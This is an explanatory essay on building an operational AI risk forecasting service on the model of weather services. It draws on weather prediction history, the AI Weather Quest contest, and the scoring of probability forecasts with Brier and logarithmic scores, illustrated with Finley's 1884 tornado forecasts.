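# A Forecasting Service for AI Risk: What It Would Take to Run One Like a Weather Service

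## What an operational forecast is, and the argument for one on AI risk

An operational forecast is one that an organization issues on a fixed schedule, takes responsibility for, and scores afterwards every time. Weather services issue them at least twice a day, and public-health agencies issue them for influenza through the winter. Most forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) don't work this way. A researcher or modelling team estimates the year by which AI will match people at nearly everything, or the probability that it will cause a catastrophe, and the estimate stands until someone offers a different one. Like a weather service, an AI forecasting service would follow a fixed schedule. It would publish probabilities for what AI systems will be able to do and the harm they will cause, compare each one with the outcome, and use the errors to improve the next round.

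The best-known one-off predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median had been 2060 a year earlier. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. If machines do outperform humans at every task in 2032, the respondents will learn only then that their forecasts were wrong, too late for the correction to be of much use.

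Asking the question repeatedly does not solve this problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus keeps a running median forecast of when AGI will arrive, which fell from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025. This median is updated more often than a survey's, but no outcome has tested it yet.

### The parts of an operational forecast

An ordinary chance-of-rain forecast has all of them. The National Weather Service's *Weather Glossary* defines a 30% chance of precipitation as a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of water, as rain or melted snow, will fall at any given point in the forecast area within a stated period, normally 12 hours. That much precipitation falling within the period is the *target*, the exactly defined quantity or event that a forecast is about, with its date and the source that will settle it. Here the source is a rain gauge, which settles the forecast by morning.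 Its reading is an *observation*, a measurement, by a known method, of the thing forecast. The National Weather Service takes such readings from stations that meet a written standard for instruments, and publishes them at least hourly.

An operational forecast also comes out on a schedule. The service's office in Burlington, Vermont, issues a seven-day forecast at least twice a day, at times it picks to suit its users. An office that issues a daily outlook for dangerous weather must do so on quiet days too, using a fixed sentence to say that it expects no hazardous weather. These quiet-day outlooks matter because a forecaster who speaks up only when alarmed leaves no record of whether staying silent was right.

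A forecast also needs a *baseline*, a simple prediction that it has to beat, such as "tomorrow will be like today" or the average for the date. Someone who forecasts a dry day in the Atacama Desert every morning will nearly always be right but will give people no new information.

A forecasting service scores every forecast, including forgotten ones. The Weather Service publishes predictions for fixed "verification points" as well as for cities, so it can compare each prediction with what happened there. *Short-term forecasts* (2026), a set of slides by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives one simple check, which is to plot the range a forecaster expected for hospital admissions and see whether the reported figures fell within it.

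An operational forecast also needs users who rely on getting it on schedule. Airlines plan flights around airport forecasts, and weather offices time their afternoon climate report to come out before the local newscasts. Because people depend on forecasts in this way, meteorologists treat "operational" as a formal status with a starting date. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS)*, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put that machine-learning model into operational use in February 2025, alongside the physics-based system it already ran.

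### Forecast, projection, nowcast, warning

People use "forecast" for several kinds of statement, each of which has to be checked differently. NFIDD's *Forecasting as an epidemiological problem*, from a course on modelling infectious disease, defines a forecast as an unconditional statement about what will happen, and a scenario as a statement about what would happen under certain conditions. An AI forecast might give the probability that some AI system will score above 90% on a named test by the end of a named year. Once that year ends, the forecast can be judged against what happened.

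A *projection* is an estimate of what would follow if named assumptions held, with no claim that they will. The scenario models in CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 6* (2026) are projections of what would happen if more people took the vaccine, or if it matched the circulating variants badly. An AI example is the Direct Approach, an interactive model by the research group Epoch AI. Users set investment growth, hardware efficiency, the pace of algorithmic progress and the amount of computing that a transformative AI system would need, and the model returns a range of dates. In March 2026, the median date was about 2033.

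The 2033 date is a forecast if someone claims the model's settings are likely to be right, and otherwise a projection. The World Bank, writing about climate models, notes that a projection becomes a prediction once someone calls it "most likely". Readers can easily take a projected AGI date as a forecast, because they remember the year and forget that the modeller wrote "if these trends continue". The difference matters for scoring, because a projection isn't wrong if its assumptions turn out to be false.

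A *nowcast* estimates the present when the data on it are late or incomplete. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Script Video4* gives an example in which hospitals report only 30% of emergency visits on the day itself, so 60 reports by evening imply about 200 visits (60 divided by 0.3). This correction can reverse the apparent trend. CDC's *Nowcasting to support outbreak response* describes how, during the measles outbreak in South Carolina, the provisional counts for December 2025 were falling while the nowcast indicated a likely rise. Partly for that reason, the state health department kept its staffing high over the holidays and began hiring more contact tracers. The nowcast did worse in early January, when cases grew fast and reporting was less complete than expected, but it was still more accurate than the raw counts.

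The matching AI example is an estimate of how much AI research AI systems already do themselves. Companies hold the best evidence, such as the share of code that their AI agents write, and outsiders work from interviews and published tests. They have no 30% to divide by. (Meteorologists use the word differently: in the WMO's *Nowcasting Guidelines*, from the World Meteorological Organization, nowcasting is detailed local forecasting from the present to six hours ahead. The epidemiologists' sense suits AI better, since so much about last month is still unknown.)

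A *warning* tells people to act. Whoever issues one has chosen a threshold and decided that the danger passes it, whereas a forecast of 30% leaves that decision to the reader. The National Weather Service issues a watch when it wants people to be alert and have a plan. It issues a warning when radar or spotters have found severe weather, or forecasters expect it in a specific area, and people in the storm's path should protect themselves. An AI warning might tell hospitals to take a piece of software offline today because AI agents are exploiting a flaw in it. The triggers that Sarma and colleagues propose are closer to a watch. Planners would revisit their assumptions once AI systems complete multiweek software projects alone, or once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

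### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of incidents

A service for AI would forecast two sorts of target. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI systems will be able to do under stated test conditions. One suitable measure is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In December 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the longest time horizon of any model had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Continuing that trend for six months gives a baseline of about nine hours. A forecaster improves on the baseline only by departing from it in the right direction or by estimating the uncertainty better than the trend line alone would allow.

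An *incident forecast* concerns harm, or a near miss, in the world. An example is the probability that a named register will record, in the first half of 2027, at least one case of an AI agent breaking into a computer system that nobody told it to attack. The forecaster must know something about *exposure*, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. If break-ins double, agents may have become more dangerous, or people may only be running twice as many of them.

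Sarma and colleagues stress that the demonstration of a capability, its wide deployment and its effects on society may each follow a different timetable, and that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, before anyone can buy it. Only capability forecasts therefore have a chance of coming early enough. Incident forecasts are closer to what people care about, much as the number of roofs a hurricane tears off matters more to them than its wind speed.

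### RAND's diagnosis

The RAND review is the fullest recent attempt to assess how far AI forecasting is from having these parts. It synthesizes published work and contains no new measurements. Language models drafted most of the prose, and four researchers directed, checked and revised it. AGI forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier years. In the review, Sarma and colleagues rate this shift as a robust signal but any particular year as a weak one.

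In their account, the field lacks infrastructure. It has no resolved forecasts of AGI against which to check *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Its benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, often saturate within two years. Nobody outside the AI companies can continuously track what their models can do, and independent researchers have not systematically tested the forecasting models that shape opinion. The leading example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, which uses quantities such as the computation a human brain performs to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Her median date for AGI was around 2050 in 2020 and around 2040 two years later. Estimates of some inputs span orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move the date by decades. The model drew thoughtful critiques, but according to the review, nobody has systematically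 tried to reproduce its results or look for coding errors.

Sarma and colleagues write that weather forecasting and macroeconomics have competing research groups, national agencies and decades of refinement behind them, while models that forecast AGI from computing power look more like early climate projection or pandemic preparedness modelling, where the stakes are high, scientists understand the dynamics poorly, and the events are too rare to give regular feedback. The comparison fits the date of AGI better than it fits AI as a whole. AGI will arrive at most once, but test results for new models come out all year, so a forecaster of those results would get feedback at a pace closer to that of seasonal influenza forecasting. Epidemiologists already run *forecast hubs* for influenza, which are public repositories where many teams forecast the same targets.

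The review's proposals rely on this difference. Since nobody can calibrate forecasters on AGI directly, Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, with standard question formats and a running record of who does well. They also recommend independent replication of the influential models, competing models built on different assumptions, and permanent testing of AI systems outside the companies, with questions that the testers keep secret or renew. They want models of how quickly capability spreads through the economy, and measures of how much AI research AI performs, which the companies would collect in formats they could later share. They propose that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They concede that most of this would come too late if AGI is only a few years off, but they defend it because building infrastructure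 that proves unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than lacking it when it is needed.

No item on that list is a body that issues forecasts on a schedule and is accountable for them, and the review's advice to users weighs somewhat against creating one. It recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. It points out that a 20% chance of an event tells an official little about whether a given action would change that chance. This objection hardly matters for a weather service, because nobody who reads a rain forecast hopes to stop the rain, but people who read AI forecasts would want both to prepare for events and to influence them. To address this, Sarma and colleagues suggest conditional questions, such as how the trajectory would differ under another policy. The answers are projections,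 and a service would probably have to publish some of them beside its forecasts.

### The argument for a service

The argument for an AI risk forecasting service is that it could learn from its scores, as weather services have, and so give people time and reason to prevent or soften the worst outcomes. The argument has five premises.

1. Forecasters can state AI capability and harm as exactly defined targets, and someone observes the outcomes promptly. Without this there is nothing to score, and the service would be a publisher of opinions.
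2. Forecasts of those targets beat simple baselines at a useful *lead time*, the time between the forecast and the event. If "the trend continues" does as well, last year's chart and a ruler can replace the service. If the advantage appears only a week ahead, it comes too late for most of what a government or an AI company could do.
3. A good record on common events justifies some trust in forecasts of rare, severe ones. The catastrophes that motivate the project have happened seldom or never, so nobody can check forecasts of them directly, and any trust in those forecasts has to come from elsewhere.
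4. Someone can act on the forecasts, and people's reactions do not make them useless. A correct forecast that nobody can use prevents no harm. *Reflexivity*, the effect of a published forecast on the event it forecasts, adds a difficulty: if an alarming forecast leads a company to fix the fault, the forecast will look wrong because it worked.
5. Some body with access to the necessary data, independence from the companies it forecasts, and steady money can keep the service going. A track record takes years to build, and it is worth little if the forecasters lose sight of the systems or come to depend on those who build them.

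If the first, second or fifth premise is false, nothing that could fairly be called a forecasting service is possible. If only the third is false, a service could still forecast test results and everyday incidents, which might interest insurers and security teams, but it could not claim to tell us much about catastrophe. If only the fourth is false, the service would produce a good scientific record but protect no one. The second and third premises are also hard to satisfy together, because skill is easier to show in forecasting more common events, and those may be less like the disaster that people built the service to foresee.

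## How weather services produce forecasts, and how they became good at it

A global weather forecasting centre takes the forecast it made a few hours ago, corrects it with new measurements, runs a model forward from the corrected state and publishes the result. It then corrects that forecast in the next round. Weather services have repeated this cycle since the 1950s, and their records show how long it takes to become good at forecasting and what the improvement depended on.

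### One turn of the cycle

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies national weather services with global forecasts, receives about 800 million observations a day. About 60 million pass quality control and become available to the forecasting system, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments, according to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues in *From space to forecast*. Satellite instruments record radiation at many wavelengths rather than measuring air temperature directly. Each gas absorbs and emits radiation in its own pattern, so ECMWF can infer temperature and humidity from these records. Stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys take readings on the spot, which help to expose biases in the satellite data.

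Even 60 million observations leave most of the atmosphere unmeasured. ECMWF fills the gaps by *data assimilation*, which combines the latest short forecast with the new measurements and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single place the sum is simple:

estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = F² / (F² + O²)

F is the typical error of the forecast and O the typical error of the instrument. The weight given to the instrument reading is K = F²/(F² + O²). Suppose the forecast was 10°C and is usually off by 2 degrees, while the thermometer reads 13°C and is usually off by 1. Then K is 4/5, and the best estimate is 10 + 4/5 × (13 − 10) = 12.4°C.

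Since 1997 ECMWF has done data assimilation for the whole globe at once, with a method called 4D-Var. The method searches for the starting state that, when the model is run forward over a window of several hours, best fits all the measurements taken in that window while staying close to the earlier forecast. The result, called the *analysis*, is the best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. Without data assimilation, forecasts would soon be little better than the average for the place and date.

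Forecasters of AI could already do the calculation for a single place, using last month's estimate of what AI systems can do as the forecast and a new test result as the thermometer reading. But they would have to know how far off each usually is, and they can learn this for the forecast only from a record of scored past forecasts. They could also measure the value of their data as ECMWF does, by running forecasts with and without a given type of observation and seeing how much worse they get without it. Such tests have shown that weather forecasts still need more wind measurements.

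A model starts from the analysis and computes how the weather will change. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) lists the laws it uses: the equations of motion for a fluid on a rotating planet, the conservation of mass, the first law of thermodynamics and the ideal gas law. Nobody can solve the resulting equations exactly, so the model divides the atmosphere into a grid and time into steps. In 2015 ECMWF's most detailed forecast covered ten days with two million columns of air and 1,440 steps of ten minutes each. The model uses approximate formulas for the average effect of anything smaller than a grid cell, such as turbulence or a single cloud.

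ECMWF also runs the model about 50 times at a coarser resolution. Each run starts from a slightly different analysis and slightly alters the model's physics, within the range of the known errors. If it rains in Manchester in 15 of 50 runs, the raw probability of rain there is 30%.

Weather models make consistent errors, so services correct the output statistically. If a model has usually forecast temperatures two degrees too low at a valley airport on clear nights, the correction adds two degrees. The practice is decades old, and the name of one such method, "Model Output Statistics", came into use at least three decades before the word "postprocessing" did (Glahn, 2020, *Operational NWP Postprocessing*).

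Finally, forecasters in the national services add local observations and their own judgement. Morone and Gillis report in *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction* that human interpretation has added a consistent amount of accuracy throughout the computer era. Weather services issue longer-range forecasts less often. Lynch (2007), in *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, describes ECMWF issuing ten-day forecasts twice a day, month-ahead forecasts once a week and six-month forecasts once a month. The same pattern would suit AI forecasts, since little that affects a two-year forecast changes in a day.

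### From Richardson to useful forecasts

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by establishing the present state of the atmosphere from observations, then using the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the surface pressure at a point in central Europe would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, but the pressure there had hardly changed. A rise of that size is more than the difference between a fine day and the centre of a severe hurricane.

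Richardson's equations were sound, but the winds and pressures in his starting data did not balance each other. The imbalance set off huge, fast waves in the calculation that the real atmosphere did not contain. Lynch rebuilt the calculation on a computer and got the same 145 hectopascals. When he filtered the imbalance out of the data before running it, the predicted pressure change was less than one hectopascal.

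In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, in a project that the mathematician John von Neumann had started at Princeton, made four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Each took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep up with the weather. Their model drastically simplified the atmosphere by treating it as a single layer, yet it reproduced the large-scale flow surprisingly well. The team then built models with two and three layers and, after some tuning, reproduced the severe storm that had struck on Thanksgiving Day 1950. The central problem of forecasting seemed solved. In Lynch's account, this success was something of a fluke, because the multi-layer models did consistently worse than the single-layer model on other days. A model of AI progress that fits the past few years could likewise do poorly on new data.

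The US Weather Bureau, Air Force and Navy set up a joint forecasting unit in 1954, and by mid-1955 it was issuing computer forecasts twice a day. According to Morone and Gillis, these "offered no competition" to hand-drawn forecasts. The unit kept issuing them anyway, and the daily routine quickly exposed the models' faults and forced practical repairs. By 1958 the forecasts had begun to show useful and steadily increasing skill.

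At two forecasts a day, two and a half years amounts to some 1,800 rounds of forecasting and checking. A service that issued AI forecasts once a month would need 150 years to complete as many. It could make up part of the difference by scoring many targets in each round, but it would learn less from targets that rise and fall together than from the same number of separate days.

After 1958, forecasts improved slowly but steadily. Forecasts three to ten days ahead have gained about one day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Lynch finds the same pace in the US record, which dates from 1955 and is the longest of its kind. In that record, 72-hour forecasts took 15 years to become as good as 36-hour forecasts had been. A one-week forecast in 2020 was about as good as a three-day forecast in 1980, according to ThatsMaths' *Weather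 Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020).

Individual improvements also took a long time. ECMWF needed more than ten years to develop 4D-Var and bring it into use. Other centres followed between 2000 and 2009.

### The two-week limit

Forecasts cannot go on gaining a day per decade for ever. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who founded chaos theory, showed that small errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is worthless. Better measurements delay this, but by less and less. An error in the position of one thundercloud grows much faster than an error in a storm system a thousand kilometres wide, and it spreads to larger scales. A finer network of instruments removes the larger, slower errors and leaves the smaller, faster ones. If the first refinement adds four days to the forecast, the next might add two and the one after that a single day, so that all possible refinements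 together would never add more than eight. Meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

How far ahead one can forecast depends on what one is forecasting. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for dangerous weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for shifts in the global circulation. At long range, only averages over wide areas and long periods can be forecast with skill. Some researchers dispute the two-week limit, as the title of *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) indicates, but it is still hard to beat the seasonal average with live forecasts for the third and fourth weeks.

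Nobody has measured how far ahead AI risks can be forecast. A service could find out by scoring its forecasts separately at each lead time and seeing where they stop beating the baseline. Until then, a cautious rule based on weather forecasting is to make forecasts less specific the further ahead they look. For example, a forecaster might try to predict how many break-ins by AI agents a register will record next year, but not which company will suffer one in October.

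### Laws, measurements and feedback

Weather forecasters benefited from known physical laws, dense measurements, and the ability to check every forecast within days. Bauer and colleagues say it is difficult to separate the contributions of models, observations, and methods of using them, because each makes the others more useful. History still allows some comparisons of their contributions.

Richardson had the laws but poor measurements and no second try, and he failed. His contemporaries in the forecasting offices had the opposite problem. They learned every day whether yesterday's forecast had been right, yet Lynch describes forecasting before computers as being in the doldrums. They worked by extrapolation, by experience and, at the Meteorological Office in London, by looking up old weather maps that resembled the current one. Feedback told them that they were wrong without telling them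 what to change. (They also had few measurements of the upper air, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, used to be much worse than those for the northern hemisphere. Abundant satellite data began to arrive around 1979, but the data alone were not enough, and the southern forecasts caught up only after 1999, when centres had learned to assimilate the data properly.

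Bauer and colleagues consider feedback a fundamental advantage of weather forecasting over many other sciences, because daily checks around the globe show which changes to a model help. AI forecasters could acquire this advantage more easily than any other, since they need only set frequent forecasting targets and score their forecasts.

### Forecasting without the equations

One objection to modelling an AI forecasting service on a weather service is that no equations like the gas law predict what next year's AI models will be able to do. If weather forecasts owe most of their accuracy to such laws, the comparison fails.

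Weather services have recently begun forecasting with machine-learned models. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) uses a neural network instead of solving the equations of motion. The network takes the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input (ECMWF 2026, slides). Sixty such steps make a 15-day forecast, which ECMWF can run in minutes. ECMWF added an ensemble version in July 2025. According to the OECD, AIFS predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones up to 20% more accurately than conventional models and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The US National Weather Service also runs machine-learned models operationally, including an ensemble that mixes them with physics-based ones, according to *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues 2026).

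AI has produced its most striking forecasting results with hurricanes. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the company's model gives an extra day of warning. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) recounts that when Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first pointed towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore. One storm proves little, as the Thanksgiving forecast showed, but the model also did well over the season up to early September. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that its track forecasts in that period were the most accurate of any publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, and that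 they beat the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. So the value that human forecasters add to a model's output, which Morone and Gillis found so steady, is no longer assured.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record-breaking heat in every region and at every lead time they considered. A model that learns from the past might still fail when something unprecedented happens, and several earlier studies had found physics-based models better at forecasting record-breaking extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues attribute many of those earlier results to comparisons between single forecasts designed to estimate different quantities.

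A forecaster can do without solving the equations, but that doesn't mean meteorology could have done without them. Most of the leading machine-learned models learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather since 1940, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*. ECMWF made ERA5 by assimilating old observations into a physics-based model, so where there were no instruments, its values are what the equations imply. AIFS also starts each forecast from an analysis produced by data assimilation (Dance, 2025). ECMWF is exploring whether a network can forecast directly from raw observations, which would test more directly how much the physics matters.

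The reply weakens the objection's conclusion less than it first seems to, because AI has no such archive either. Sampled every six hours, the weather record since 1940 contains more than 120,000 successive states of the atmosphere. Forecasters of AI have a few years of test results on short-lived benchmarks. The atmosphere also obeys the same laws now as in 1940, so old weather remains a good guide to new weather. But AI developers keep changing how they build and train their systems, so a pattern learned from the models of 2023 may not hold for those of 2027. This instability is a more serious obstacle than the lack of equations. Forecasters can partly cope by keeping lead times short and giving recent data more weight, but both leave them with less to learn from.

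### The AI Weather Quest

Since August 2025 ECMWF has run a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, which asks people to make live forecasts of something barely predictable, as a forecasting service for AI would. Each week, teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall around the world for two periods, 19 to 25 and 26 to 32 days ahead. They give the probability of each of five ranges, from unusually low to unusually high. ECMWF publishes the scores every week, using climatology, the normal spread of weather for the place and season, as the baseline.

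Most entries did not beat climatology. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat it at both lead times between September and November 2025, and seven did between December and February. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams entered 60 models in the autumn and 66 in the winter, though many received no overall score for the season because they did not forecast every variable every week.

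MicroEnsemble, a team led by Microsoft, won both periods with a system that used machine learning to correct the output of ECMWF's physics-based model. According to MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*, the correction doubled the skill of the forecasts that ECMWF had already adjusted in the usual way, and no other entry significantly beat those forecasts for all three variables at both lead times. The best purely data-driven system, from ECMWF's own team, improved significantly on the physics-based model mainly for rainfall. According to an ECMWF (2026) press release, the team that came second for the third week ahead in winter used a simple rainfall method that took fewer than 100 additional lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. Other teams led from March to May 2026, according to ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*.

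More than 45 teams had taken part by the end of the first year, and ECMWF (2026) found that the number of models beating climatology rose over the contest's periods. Talib and colleagues had suggested in March that teams were refining their systems. In August an adviser to the contest asked whether the improvement came from those teams or from newcomers. ECMWF checked, and its *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes much of the rise to new models. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number beating climatology stayed roughly stable.

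A year of weekly scores therefore did more to attract good forecasters than to improve the ones already competing. A year is short for meteorology, and the newcomers may have learned from methods that earlier teams published. Still, a new service for AI would be unwise to depend on one in-house team improving with practice. It should let outsiders forecast the same targets and expect some of its early gains to come from them.

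## How probability forecasts are scored and combined

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Working from surface weather maps, he stated, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for a tornado. In July he published the results for March to May, counting "favourable" as a forecast that a tornado would come. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools them into one table:

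| | Tornado came | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

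Yet Finley's forecasts did have some skill. A tornado came after 28% of his "favourable" forecasts and after only 0.9% of the others. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't show this, because nearly all the cases had no tornado and those are easy to get right. Gilbert therefore subtracted the hits expected by chance. Placing 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 cases would produce 1.8 hits on average, and with those removed Finley scored 0.216 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51), subtracted the share of cases without a tornado in which he had raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752), and got 0.523. A third measure, the Heidke skill score, rates Finley 36% better than chance, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre.

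All three numbers are above zero, so Finley beat chance. But they differ widely because each weights misses and false alarms differently. A service that chose its measure after seeing its results could more than double its apparent success.

Forecasters now express any score relative to a baseline as *skill*:

skill = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the baseline, and a negative skill is worse than the baseline. Measured by percentage correct, Finley's skill was −0.86 against a baseline of always forecasting no tornado.

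### The Brier score and its three parts

The most common measure for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1.

Finley's forecasts show why probabilities are worth stating. A flat "tornado" or "no tornado" amounts to a probability of 100% or 0%, so each of his 95 mistakes costs a full point. Suppose he had instead said 28% whenever he thought conditions favourable and 0.9% whenever he did not. He would have been using exactly the same judgement, and his score would have been less than half as large:

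| Forecast | Total of squared errors | Brier score | Skill against the 1.8% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's, as 100% or 0% | 95.0 | 0.0339 | −0.90 |
| "Never", 0% every time | 51.0 | 0.0182 | −0.02 |
| The average frequency, 1.8% every time | 50.1 | 0.0179 | 0 |
| Finley's, as 28% or 0.9% | 43.0 | 0.0153 | 0.14 |

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. To find them, group together all the forecasts that gave the same probability p, and let n be the number in a group, f the frequency with which the event happened in that group, and F its frequency over all N forecasts:

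Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum of n × (p − f)², divided by N

resolution = sum of n × (f − F)², divided by N

uncertainty = F × (1 − F)

Reliability is the penalty for bad calibration, for instance when events given 30% happen half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likelier cases from less likely ones, and a higher value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so no forecaster can change it. Summed over his 2,803 forecasts, Finley's yes-or-no score is 52.0 for reliability, minus 7.1 for resolution, plus 50.1 for uncertainty, which comes to 95.0. Restating each yes as 28% and each no as 0.9% removes the reliability penalty and leaves resolution unchanged. Dividing the resolution of 7.1 by the uncertainty of 50.1 gives the skill of 0.14. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got the same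 figure, 0.142, within months of Finley's paper, using a formula that is algebraically identical for a yes-or-no table.

So calibration can be corrected afterwards, but resolution cannot. Bonavita and Geer (2025) make this point about weather models in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, and add that the statistics must stay the same. Finley's statistics changed. A tornado followed 6 of his 43 "favourable" forecasts in March but 11 of 25 in April, so if he had used March's results to correct April's forecasts, he would have said 14% when the right figure was 44%. An AI forecasting service would probably have this problem often, since AI systems change faster than a region's climate.

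A *reliability diagram* shows calibration by plotting the observed frequency of events against their stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal, and points below it mean the stated probabilities were too high.

It takes many forecasts to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. If an event has a true chance of 30% each time, a forecaster who always says 30% has an expected Brier score only 0.01 better than one who always says 40%. The standard deviation of the difference on a single forecast is about 0.09. It would therefore take about 340 independent forecasts for the gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual mark of statistical significance. With monthly forecasts of one AI target, that would take 28 years.

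### Why a proper score rewards honesty

Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates three ways a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), and help someone make a better decision (value). *Forecast verification*, a guide by the JWGFVR, a working group of verification specialists, gives the example of a model that forecasts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Its forecasts have poor quality by most measures but may be very valuable to the person writing the public forecast. Scores measure quality, but a badly chosen score can damage consistency, because a forecaster may get a better score by stating something they don't believe.

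Take a forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance that a register will record a break-in by an AI agent this quarter. If they state the probability x, the Brier score they expect is

0.3 × (1 − x)² + 0.7 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.3)²

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 30% likely and reports a probability x. If the service scores forecasts by the squared distance between x and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), and lower scores are better, the forecaster's expected score is best when x is 0.3. They expect 0.21 if they say 30%, 0.25 if they say 50% and 0.30 if they say 0%. If the service used the plain distance instead, the expected score would be 0.3 + 0.4x, which is 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for 0%. A forecaster who wanted to win would then say 0% about every event they thought less than 50% likely, and the service would get no warning of a 30% risk.

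*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a score as *proper* if forecasters can expect no better score from stating a distribution other than the one they believe, and *strictly proper* if they would expect a worse score from stating any other distribution. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Improper scores can look sensible. Until its 2018/19 edition, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge credited teams with the probability they had put on the observed range and on neighbouring ranges, because a near miss is still useful to a health department. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this made the score improper. Suppose a team believes the low, middle and high ranges have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the tolerance is one range either way. The team gets full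 credit whatever happens if it puts 100% on the middle range, but if it reports its actual beliefs, it gets full credit only when the middle range occurs.

Gneiting and Raftery note that even the skill score is generally improper, though when it is based on the Brier score, the gain from gaming it becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They also warn that raw scores are comparable only between forecasters who faced exactly the same cases, since some cases are harder than others.

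The main alternative to the Brier score for single events is the *logarithmic score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In base 2, the penalty when an event happens is 1 point if it was forecast at 50%, 6.6 if it was forecast at 1% and 10.0 if it was forecast at 0.1%. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but the two differ most on rare events. Suppose the true chance of some harm is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. The second forecaster's expected Brier score is less than 1% worse than the first's, but the expected logarithmic score is about 25% worse. This is an argument for using the logarithmic score in a service concerned with severe AI incidents.

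The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, so one such mistake makes a forecaster's average penalty infinite. The CDC challenge capped the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues point out that the cap makes the score improper. The easier remedy is to forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, which nobody should make about AI.

### Scoring forecasts of a number

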